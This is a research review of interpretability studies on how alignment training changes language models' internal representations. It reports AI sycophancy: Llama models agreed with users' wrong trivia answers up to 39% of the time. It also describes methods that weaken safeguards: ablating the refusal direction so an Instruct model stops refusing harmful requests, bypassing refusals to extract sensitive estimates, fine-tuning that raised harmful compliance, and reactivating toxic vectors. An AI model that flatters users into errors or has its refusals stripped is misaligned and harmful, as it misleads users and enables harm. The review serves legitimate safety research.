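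The base model's direction also worked for steering the Instruct model. Adding it switched the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding that model's own direction. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the two effects never differed by more than 0.04.

The prompt design may have made this persistence easy to find. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended where the model had to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the probes read that last token. The direction may therefore partly represent the next word instead of the truth of the statement. Base and aligned models both have to produce these words through their output layers, which would keep such a direction stable even if the model's representation of truth changed. Du and colleagues also had no control model with unrelated training, although a control matters less when the probes find little change.

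Du and colleagues used activation patching to study factual knowledge. They took pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied hidden states from the true statement into the false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded how far each copy moved the answer towards "TRUE". The resulting maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets, although individual positions differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

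Patching between models was less symmetrical. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked in the aligned model, but those from the aligned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that alignment training kept the old representations usable and added new ones. The successful patches are stronger evidence than a transferred probe that the old representations persisted, because the aligned model's later layers had to use the base model's hidden states.

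Du and colleagues also looked for what causes a model's confidence to change after alignment training. They examined entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last feed-forward layer that sharpen or flatten the token probabilities without changing which token ranks first. The base and aligned models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so they conclude that these neurons do not explain the change in confidence. But they identified the neurons from the weights, and neurons with unchanged weights can still become more or less active if the hidden states they receive have changed.

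### Sycophancy before and after an update

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, measured how often Llama 70B agreed with a user's wrong answers to trivia questions before and after Meta updated its alignment training. The prompts had the form "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?", where X was wrong. Llama 3.1 70B agreed 39% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but the updated training, agreed 3.5% of the time.

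Pandey ranked each model's 5,120 attention heads by how much their output differed between when the user was wrong and when the user was right. Pandey also ranked them by how much their output differed between false and true statements with no user opinion. The top 72 heads in each ranking had 57 in common in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3, compared with about one expected by chance. Pandey concludes that the same heads detect errors in both settings and that alignment training "masks but does not remove this circuit".

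Each of these counts compares two rankings within one model. They show that error detection for users and for plain statements overlaps in both versions. Finding out whether the 51 heads in Llama 3.3 are among the 57 in Llama 3.1 would require comparing the lists across versions. The evidence also concerns heads and directions, so it does not provide an accuracy profile before and after training.

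The overlap seems to predate alignment training. In the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the two rankings shared 7 of their top 15 heads, about ten times the number expected by chance.

Ablating the direction that separates wrong users from right ones raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3. The newer model therefore seems to rely more on detecting the user's error. The increases are weaker evidence for a hidden tendency to agree, because a model that cannot detect an error would probably agree more often even if training had removed all flattery. Even with the direction removed, Llama 3.3 agreed about 30% of the time, less than Llama 3.1 did without intervention.

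Meta's update may have changed many things besides sycophancy, so Pandey also ran a controlled experiment, using DPO to train two smaller aligned models on 1,000 pairs of replies. The preferred reply corrected the user when they were mistaken and agreed when they were right. For comparison, Pandey ran a sham version, a control that few studies of this kind include, with the same prompts but the preferred reply chosen at random.

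| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after DPO | AUROC before | AUROC after DPO | AUROC after sham DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The AUROC columns show how well a probe trained at one layer to tell wrong users from right ones separates false statements from true ones. DPO cut sycophancy by 93% and 46%, while the AUROC changed by 0.008 and 0.026. Pandey had decided in advance to count any change smaller than 0.05 as not meaningful. That is better practice than reporting that a difference was not statistically significant, since a small or noisy sample can hide a real difference.

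For Mistral, this is good evidence that behaviour can change almost completely while a related signal stays decodable. The Gemma result is weaker evidence. Its probe started at only 0.674, so a drop of 0.026 is about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the test used layer 14 although a probe at layer 22 of the same model reached 0.83. Pandey uses "transfer" to mean the move from one task to the other, and does not describe applying a probe from the original model to the trained one. The signal could therefore have changed direction during training without affecting these scores.

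### Answers that aligned models decline to give

Alignment training can also stop a model from giving an answer at all. Aligned models often decline to estimate a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Such figures may have no reliable true value, so *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) examines only what a model would say if it answered.

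Shrivastava and Holtzman gave three base models the neutral prompt "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, an occupation, a political figure or an invented person. They trained probes on the hidden states to predict each base model's numerical answers to the sensitive questions. They then applied these probes unchanged to the aligned versions and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when the researchers got around their refusals.

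On many questions, especially those about countries, the transferred probes predicted these answers about as well as probes fitted to the aligned model. They did much worse on political figures and invented names, where probes fitted to the aligned model were often poor too. Shrivastava and Holtzman therefore say that representations of some refused information "may be persistent" through alignment training.

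The information that persists after alignment training may be quite general. For instance, a country's wealth probably correlates with the figures a model would give for many social statistics. A probe could then predict a refused answer from an ordinary representation of wealth, which there is no reason to expect alignment training to change. The probes might succeed this way even if the model had no separate estimate of average IQ and generated a plausible number when pressed for one.

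To test whether the models use the information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them which of two countries or occupations ranked higher on a property, and built a ranking from thousands of these comparisons. For two properties of occupations, the ranking's correlation with the probes' predictions exceeded 0.7. They take this as a sign that the information influences related decisions. But the comparisons were about the same properties the probes predicted, again with the refusals bypassed, and a correlation cannot show that the answers depended on the direction the probe found. They also report only the best layer for each question, and the models they tested have 2 to 9 billion weights.

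### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide full profiles from before and after training, although this training weakened safety instead of adding it. They fine-tuned the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. After training, the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

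One set of probes separated 300 harmful requests from 300 ordinary instructions. Their accuracy was 0.981 before alignment training and 0.983 after in the 3B model, and 0.983 and 0.986 in the 7B model. A second set was trained only on the harmful requests to predict whether the model would refuse. Before alignment training, these probes did better than always guessing "refuse" in some middle and later layers. Afterwards, they did no better than that guess at any layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it.

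The two results are not equally reliable. The labels for harm stayed the same, so the probes were trained on the same task before and after alignment training. That task may have been easy, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on such data respond largely to style.

The labels for refusal came from each model's own behaviour, so training changed them. The original 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 requests, so always guessing the more common label was right about 91% of the time, and a perfect probe could have beaten that by only 9 points. After training, the same kind of guess was right about 80% of the time. Part of the fall in probe accuracy therefore comes from the change in the mix of labels. The fine-tuned models still refused most harmful requests, so a probe that does no better than this guess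 does not mean that they had stopped refusing.

The second set of probes may also have failed because they read the last token of the prompt, which was too early. The fine-tuning examples all included a long passage of reasoning before the answer, and so did most of the new harmful replies. If that reasoning determines whether the fine-tuned models comply, the decision doesn't yet exist at the last prompt token, and probes on later tokens might find it. A transferred probe would also help by showing whether the original refusal direction still ranks the requests in the right order.

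An intervention gives better evidence that refusal representations were involved. Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving hidden states along a direction that separates refusing replies from compliant ones. Applying the penalty to layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model reduced the share of requests it fulfilled from 25.3% to 11.3%. In the 3B model, their diagnostics had found the strongest safety-specific change in layers 20 to 26, but penalising those layers left the rate at 18.7%. The rate returned to 10.0% only when they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32.

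Du and colleagues found that ordinary alignment training changes the refusal direction too. To find this direction in each version of Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then removed it from runs with harmful requests or added it to runs with harmless ones. The table shows the share of replies that opened with a refusal.

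| Model receiving the intervention | Harmful, no change | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |

The Instruct model's own direction controlled its refusals almost completely, while the base model's direction had hardly any effect on them. This looks like the outcome in the second row of the table, where the label remains decodable but along a new direction.

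However, removing the base model's direction had little effect even in the base model, where it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%. With so few refusals, the difference between the two kinds of request would mostly reflect their harmfulness or style, which Zhao and colleagues have shown to be separable from refusal. Training may have built a largely new refusal mechanism rather than rotated an existing direction. Du and colleagues also selected the most effective layer and token position for the direction, and if these differed between models, that alone could make the directions dissimilar.

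### Six preference methods compared

The clearest reports of change in decodability come from Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three small models with six preference-training methods. Besides DPO, they used PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, and GRPO, a variant that scores several replies to a prompt against one another. They also used SimPO, which simplifies DPO by dropping the comparison with the original model; ORPO, which combines a preference term with supervised fine-tuning; and KTO, which learns from single replies labelled desirable or undesirable.

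For each model, probes refitted at every layer predicted which of two replies to the same prompt was preferred and which was rejected, using the difference between the replies' hidden states. The table gives accuracy at the best layer, with the layer in brackets.

| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% (19) | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) |
| PPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) |
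| SimPO | 76.6% (18) | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) |
| GRPO | 81.8% (19) | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) |
| KTO | 92.2% (22) | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) |
| DPO | 76.7% (18) | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) |
| ORPO | 76.9% (18) | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) |

The effect of alignment training on probe scores depended on the method and, for DPO and ORPO, also on the model. GRPO and KTO made preferences easier to decode in all three models, while PPO and SimPO barely changed the scores. DPO and ORPO lowered them by 4 to 6 points in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

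All three starting models were public instruction-tuned versions, so the row labelled "None" does not represent base models. The comparison shows the effect of further preference training on models that had already had some. The researchers trained no control model on unrelated data. They also did not test probes from the starting models on the DPO-trained ones, so the table cannot show whether DPO weakened the old signal or moved it.

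The probe data may also have differed between methods. Sinha and colleagues used different versions of one preference dataset to suit the methods and drew the probe examples from the "corresponding" version. Data differences cannot explain all the results, because DPO and SimPO shared a version, as did PPO and GRPO, yet the methods in each pair had different effects. KTO used a version of its own, so its large gains are the hardest to attribute to the method itself.

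A later peak in probe accuracy also may not mean that training moved preferences into later layers. In Llama, the peak moved from layer 11 to layer 24 after KTO and to layer 25 after ORPO. Sinha and colleagues describe the profiles as having two humps, one in the early-middle layers and one in the later ones. If the humps are of similar height, a small change in either can move the peak from one to the other.

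Probe accuracy can change without a matching change in conversation quality, as measured by MT-Bench, a test that another language model grades out of 10. KTO raised probe accuracy in Llama by more than 11 points but left its average grade almost unchanged, at 6.31 compared with 6.33 before. DPO lowered probe accuracy by 4 points, while the grade rose slightly to 6.45. ORPO reduced Llama's grade to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. Llama's lower probe accuracy after ORPO therefore comes from a badly damaged model and is weak evidence about successful alignment training. ORPO ran at ten times DPO's learning rate, so the damage may be due more to the settings than to the method.

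Sinha and colleagues attribute the two declines to different causes. They trained crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary of features for a pair of models, and report that DPO rotated many shared features while ORPO weakened them. This explanation is tentative because about 95% of the dictionary entries were inactive by the end of training and the researchers ran no interventions.

### Whether alignment masks behaviour or removes it

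Many of these studies support some version of the claim that alignment training hides a behaviour but leaves its source in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small base model. They fitted a probe for toxic comments to the original model's last layer and used it to find feed-forward vectors that make insults and swearwords more likely. DPO then reduced the average toxicity of the model's replies, as scored by an automated detector, from 0.453 to 0.208.

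DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. Many small changes across the network moved the hidden states away from the region that activates these vectors, so the vectors contributed less to the output. Lee and colleagues conclude that the capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they made the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors. They identified the parts that produced the behaviour, showed that those parts survived, and used them to bring the behaviour back, which is the evidence needed to claim that training masked it. They fitted no new probes after DPO, so the study does not compare probe profiles before and after training.

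Decodability alone is much weaker evidence for masking, because aligned behaviour often depends on the information that remains decodable. To refuse harmful requests, a model has to distinguish them from harmless ones, and to correct users' mistakes, it has to detect them. Probes for harm or error should therefore succeed whether alignment training hid the unwanted behaviour or removed it. In Pandey's results, the signal that survived was error detection, which does not show what happened to the tendency to agree. Tam's finding that party remains decodable in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has the same limit, since a model can recognise a partisan tweet without being disposed to write one.

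Alignment training appears to keep most of what the base model learned about sensitive subjects and to change how the model acts on it, although the comparisons behind this conclusion are incomplete. Truth directions and factual representations from base models still worked in aligned models, as did some of the directions that predict refused answers. Base models show little refusal, however, and the direction that controls it after training seems to be largely new.

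| Study | Refitted probes | Probes transferred from old model to new | Control with unrelated training | Layers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, truthfulness | Yes | Yes | No | One |
| Shrivastava and Holtzman | Yes | Yes | No | Best layer |
| Pandey, targeted DPO | Apparently | No | Sham DPO | One |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | All |
| Sinha and colleagues | Yes | No | No | All |

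None of the five papers combines results for every layer with both kinds of probe and a control. Two of them report every layer, but neither compares a base model with the same model after alignment training.

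## Where alignment training acts: weights, activations and behaviour

Researchers who ask which layers alignment training changes have answered "the last", "the middle" and "the early" ones, sometimes for the same model. The answers conflict less than they seem to, because "where" can mean three different things:

- the layers whose weights changed most
- the layers at which the hidden states differ most from those of the earlier model
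- the layers whose changed weights produce the new behaviour

### How a small early change grows

Write $h_l$ for a text's hidden states after layer $l$ in the earlier model, $h'_l$ for those in the newly trained one, and $\delta_l$ for the difference between them. Each layer computes its update from the hidden states it receives, with the function $u_l$ before training and $u'_l$ after. The difference then grows or shrinks from layer to layer as follows:

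$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + \big[u'_l(h'_l) - u_l(h'_l)\big] + \big[u_l(h'_l) - u_l(h_l)\big]$$

The first bracket comes from the layer's new weights. The second comes from applying the old weights to a changed input, so it can be large even if training didn't change the layer's weights.

Suppose training makes layer 2 of a ten-layer model add an extra 0.1 along one direction whenever a request is harmful. Each later layer adds half of its input along that direction, as it did before training. The extra 0.1 grows by 50% per layer and reaches 2.6 after layer 10, which is enough to make the model refuse. Training changes the weights of layer 10 much more than those of layer 2, so that layer 10 adds 3 units along a second direction. This raises every token's score equally, so the token probabilities do not change.

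| Layer | Size of weight change | Distance between old and new hidden states | Harmful request, old weights put back in this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | Model answers |
| 3 to 9 | 0 | 0.15, rising to 1.7 | Model refuses |
| 10 | 5 | 3.9 | Model refuses |

Both the weights and the hidden states changed most at layer 10, but the refusal comes from layer 2. Activation patching would not single out layer 2 either, because copying the trained model's hidden state into the original model after any layer from 2 to 10 produces the refusal.

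An accuracy profile does not show where alignment training changed the weights, where it changed the activations, or which of those changes altered the model's behaviour. Probes do not measure weights, refitted probes can adapt to hidden states that have moved, and probe accuracy does not test what causes the output. If harmfulness was perfectly decodable at every layer before training, refitted probes would score 100% at every layer both before and after training, so the two profiles would be identical.

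### Evidence for the last layers

An early study, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020), found that fine-tuning changes more layers for some tasks than for others. The researchers fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT separately on sentence inference, question answering and dependency parsing, which labels the grammatical relations between words. They measured how similar each pair of tokens was within each model, then correlated the original model's similarities with those of each fine-tuned model. The inference and question-answering models differed from the original mainly in the top layers, while the parsing model differed from about layer 5 upwards.

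Fine-tuning BERT changed 23 of 24 probe scores by less than 3 points, across eight kinds of linguistic label and three fine-tuned models. By comparison, a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than the original. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserved the linguistic information, even though it changed the hidden states.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also found the largest differences near the top, in Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which resembles the BERT measure. CKA equals 1 when two models arrange a set of texts in the same pattern, even if one pattern is rotated. In the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The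 distance between the two models' average hidden states was below 1 for most layers and above 12 at the end.

The distance exaggerates the late change, because hidden states in both models become much larger near the final layer. CKA does not depend on their overall size, and 0.94 is still a high similarity. But this form of CKA is biased upwards when there are fewer texts than dimensions in a hidden state (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*), so values close to 1 are weak evidence that little has changed.

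Zhao and colleagues measured weight change in each layer as the square root of the sum of squared changes in its attention weights. In OLMo 2 13B, this was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose from the midpoint to over 0.10 at the last layer. The measure omits the feed-forward weights, which changed more than the attention weights in a separate study of instruction tuning, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

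The researchers also used different training runs for the two measurements. They measured weight change in models they fine-tuned themselves, but took the hidden states from released models. They report a correlation of -0.79 across layers between weight change and the cosine similarity of the hidden states. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that change steadily with depth will be correlated.

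Zhao and colleagues use each layer's output to predict the next token directly, which they call layer-wise probing but is closer to the logit lens. In OLMo 2 32B, accuracy was below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, then climbed to over 0.60 on MMLU before falling to 0.52 at the last layer. They link the late rise to the emergence of task adaptation. The rise also reflects output format, because a middle layer can hold the answer in a form that the output layer cannot decode, as the logit lens results for GPT-Neo 2.7B showed.

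### Swapping layers and training only some of them

To test which layers affect performance, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base models and their fine-tuned counterparts. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences, one to three questions in every thousand, are too small to rank the layers. They also don't rule out that some layers matter, because fine-tuning may hardly have changed the MMLU score, leaving little difference for a swap to locate.

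Their strongest result comes from restricting where training can act. They divided the network's layers into fifths and trained adapters either in all layers or in only some of the fifths, keeping the number of trainable weights about the same. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the fifths numbered from the bottom of the network.

| Model | Adapters in all layers | Best restricted version | Fifths with adapters |
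|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 | Second |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 | Second to fourth |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 | Second and third |

Training only the bottom fifth gave 0.22 in the 13B model, and training only the top fifth of the 1B model gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for all layers. The best set of layers differs from model to model. Picking the best of several sets inflates its score somewhat, but that alone would not easily explain the gain of nearly 10 points in the 7B model. The paper describes the best-scoring fifth in that model as upper-middle, but according to the paper's own notation, that fifth is second from the bottom.

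Zhao and colleagues' results support the claim that adapters for these tasks work best away from both ends of the network. This is narrower than their conclusion that effective alignment is "architecturally localized rather than distributed". When training could change every layer, the attention weights changed most at the top. The best layers to train can therefore differ from the layers that unrestricted training changes most, much as the best layer for editing a fact can differ from the layer where tracing locates it.

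### A claim for the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, places human preferences in the middle layers, based on tests of one model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 80 pairs of replies. People had preferred one reply in each pair. Chaudhury copied hidden states from the Instruct model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how this changed the difference in log-probability between the preferred reply and the rejected one. The difference rose most in favour of the preferred reply when the copied states came from the middle layers.

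A regression then related the size of this gain to the distance between the two models' hidden states at each of the 16 layers:

$$\text{predicted gain} = \beta_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{15} \beta_l \,\lVert h'_l - h_l \rVert$$

Chaudhury fitted the regression with LASSO, a method that shrinks coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation that alignment is concentrated there.

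That coefficient is -0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 predicted a smaller gain. The regression also uses only the size of the difference, so it can't distinguish a hidden state that moved towards the preferred reply from one that moved equally far away from it. LASSO's selection of a single layer is also weak evidence of localisation, because differences at neighbouring layers tend to be similar, and LASSO often keeps one of several similar predictors and drops the rest.

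The patching result, which does not depend on the regression, supports the claim that middle-layer states from the Instruct model are sufficient to raise the base model's preference for the chosen replies. Patching in random activations or the base model's own states had almost no effect, so the gain does not come from disturbing the model. But copying base states into the Instruct model changed little, so the experiment does not show that the middle-layer states are necessary. It also does not show that training changed the middle layers' weights, because the hidden state after layer 8 includes the output of the layers below.

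The weak effect in the late layers is puzzling. If the patch replaced the states of every token, patching the last layer would give the base model almost exactly the Instruct model's margin. A small effect there would then mean that the two models' margins were already similar, and that the peak effect in the middle layers is larger than the difference it is supposed to explain. Comparing each patched margin with the Instruct model's own would show whether this is the case.

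Chaudhury also found that four directions at layer 9 reproduced nearly all of the patching effect. This suggests the relevant difference is simple, but gives little evidence of which layer created it. Chaudhury labels the tuned model "DPO" in the figures but describes it in the text as having received supervised fine-tuning, so the results are not specific to preference optimisation.

### Early weights with late effects

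Swapping layers reveals more when training has clearly changed the behaviour. Laubrock tested judgements of this kind in OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, two 32-layer models whose developers released a version after each training stage. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text and, in another task, whether negated statements about cities and countries were true.

Laubrock scored the answers with $d'$, the gap between the two classes' average scores measured in standard deviations, and estimated it from AUROC. Guessing gives 0, and a negative value means the model tends to rank the cases in the wrong order. The table shows the results for Apertus when Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other.

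| Layers 1 to 8 | Layers 9 to 32 | Authorship of textbook summaries | Truth of negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | -0.87 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | -0.04 | 4.15 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | -0.50 | 1.21 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the authorship judgements worse, and changing the first eight layers was enough to cause or remove the damage. The same training repaired the judgements of negated statements, mostly through layers 9 to 16. So the layers responsible depended on the judgement, even within one model and one stage of training.

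Some of the combined models score outside the range of the two originals. The -0.50 for authorship is worse than either, and taking only the first layer from the fine-tuned model gave 0.73, better than either. Combining models can itself affect the score, especially on a task where both originals perform close to chance. On a control task where fine-tuning had changed performance little, every combination in Apertus scored within 0.02 of the originals' range.

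Laubrock then copied hidden states between the versions to locate the authorship difference in later layers. At layer 16, exchanging the states of the text's tokens changed nothing. Exchanging the states of the question and answer cue that follow the text moved the fine-tuned Apertus from -0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. By the middle of the network, the early weight changes were affecting the answer through the tokens after the text.

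Transferred probes show a matching pattern. At the tokens of the text, moving a probe between the base and final versions of six models reduced $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, the reduction grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the top third of the network. Much as in the ten-layer example, the hidden states that produce the answer differed most between versions near the top, although for authorship, the responsible weights in Apertus and OLMo 2 were in the lower half.

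The effect of tuning on late layers can also depend on how it changes the earlier ones. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) replaced the base model's late layers with the tuned model's and measured how much this favoured the tuned model's next token. Zhou made this swap once with hidden states from the base model's earlier layers and once with hidden states from the tuned model's earlier layers. The difference between the two results shows how much the effect of the late change depends on the early change.

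| Tuned models | Effect on base model's states | Effect on tuned model's states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five instruction-tuned families | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | -0.15 |

Effects are measured in logits, the scores that the output layer gives to tokens. In the instruction-tuned models, the late layers had less than a third of their usual effect when the earlier layers came from the base model. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, the late layers had just as large an effect with the base model's earlier layers as with their own.

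To find a cause, Zhou trained pairs of models on identical replies. One model in each pair learned to give these replies to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a certain format, and the other to invented codes such as "::DAX::". Learning the codes made the late layers depend more on the early ones, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. The replies a model learns therefore don't fully determine how the change from training is divided across its layers.

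### Components that carry a behaviour without having changed

A component that training barely changed can still be essential to a new behaviour, because it may pass on a signal that changed earlier in the model. Sun and colleagues tested this by copying either the activations or the weights of single components from an Instruct model into its base model. Their main example was an instruction to reply in capital letters. They measured how far each copy moved the base model's hidden state towards a direction associated with following the instruction.

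Copying activations pointed to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to feed-forward neurons in shallow layers. Restoring the heads alone recovered little of the behaviour, but restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons supply the signal and the heads gather and route it. Because they measured the direction at a fixed middle-to-late layer, their method could not identify components above that layer as sources.

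Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a similar separation for misleading cues such as "I think the answer is B". In three of five aligned models, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs from a run without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. But restoring the base-model weights of the most important heads barely changed how often the models followed cues. Copying a fine-tuned model's early layers into its base model made the base model follow cues more.

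Gupta and colleagues also compared two models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthened the effect of cues. They swapped the attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) between the two versions in six middle layers, just below the heads that read the cue. This moved the effect of suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. In one model, the first random controls moved it about as far, but only when they included a layer containing another important head. Later controls that excluded this layer stayed below 30%. The swap doesn't show where the changed weights are, because attention patterns also depend on hidden states from the layers below.

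The same distinction applies to late suppression in *The Wrong Kind of Right*. Using the logit lens, Deng and colleagues found that answer scores for the stereotyped and comparison versions of a question differed most at layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 of 32 in Mistral 7B and layer 61 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. Their head ablations, by contrast, identified components that many failures in Llama and Mistral depend on.

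Neither measurement shows which weights alignment training changed. The heads may already have worked the same way in the base model and only received a different signal after training, as seems to have happened with misleading cues. Restoring the base-model weights in Llama's ten heads would test this. If the failures remained, the relevant change would have to be in other weights.

### Comparing features with crosscoders

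Researchers use crosscoders to look for changes without choosing a label in advance. Each feature in a crosscoder's shared dictionary has one direction in the base model and another in the tuned one. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero, the feature seems to be new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many features that seem new after chat-tuning are artefacts. The standard method of training crosscoders penalises the length of each direction, so it can shrink the base model's direction for a feature to zero even though the base model uses that feature a little. It can also list a feature as new when the base model represents the same thing with other dictionary entries. Many of the 3,176 features that the standard method marked as specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were also present in the base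 model.

A different method, which keeps only the most active features, largely avoided these errors. The chat-specific features it found included ones for false information, personal questions and several triggers of refusal. But Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders only on layer 13, in the middle of the network, so their results show how the hidden states differ there but not which layers caused the difference.

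The choice of crosscoder also affects whether researchers find a change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Its own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the original and fine-tuned models, found features that affected the trained behaviour in all ten. The earlier methods did so in at most six, so failing to find a new feature is weak evidence that training added none.

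### Localised or distributed

The case for localised change is that intervening on a few attention heads or one block of layers can reverse much of a behaviour. In the study of misleading cues, adding a single direction at layer 12 of base Llama 3.1 8B made it follow cues on 87% of test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. One direction is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but training could still have produced it through changes spread over many layers.

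Evidence for distributed change comes from how the layers work together. In the models Laubrock studied, the effect on authorship judgements built up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2. The late layers of instruction-tuned models lost most of their effect without the matching early layers. Ablating ten heads corrected few of Gemma's stereotype failures. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) swapped hidden states between two training stages of a model that writes out arithmetic, and found no sign that the later stage had changed how the model represents a carried digit. This would fit a change spread over more tokens or layers, but the test used only 15 pairs of problems.

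Behaviour can thus depend on a few components even when the weight changes that feed them are widespread. How widespread the changes are varies with the model and its training. When supervised fine-tuning repaired judgements of negated statements, the statement's own tokens carried up to 82% of the repair in OLMo 2 but at most 23% in Apertus. Zhou's measure of how much late-layer changes rely on early-layer ones ranged from -0.54 to +2.20 logits across seven models tested with the same prompts and the same layer dividing early from late. All seven were trained from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, so architecture cannot explain the range. The six preference methods that Sinha and colleagues compared also had different effects on probe accuracy in the same starting models.

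Training can also change the depth at which a model uses information without shifting the probe peak to match. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) patched hidden states while models answered questions about grammatical control, such as who is to leave in "Ann promised Bob to leave". In base Qwen3 0.6B, probe accuracy peaked at layer 18 and patching helped most at layers 18 to 20. In the Instruct version, the probe peak was about two layers lower, but patching helped most at layer 26. Patching covered only the layers from the probe peak upwards, so it could not have revealed an earlier site in either model. Even so, the probe peaks alone would suggest that training moved the processing slightly earlier, but the patching results suggest that the model now uses the information later.
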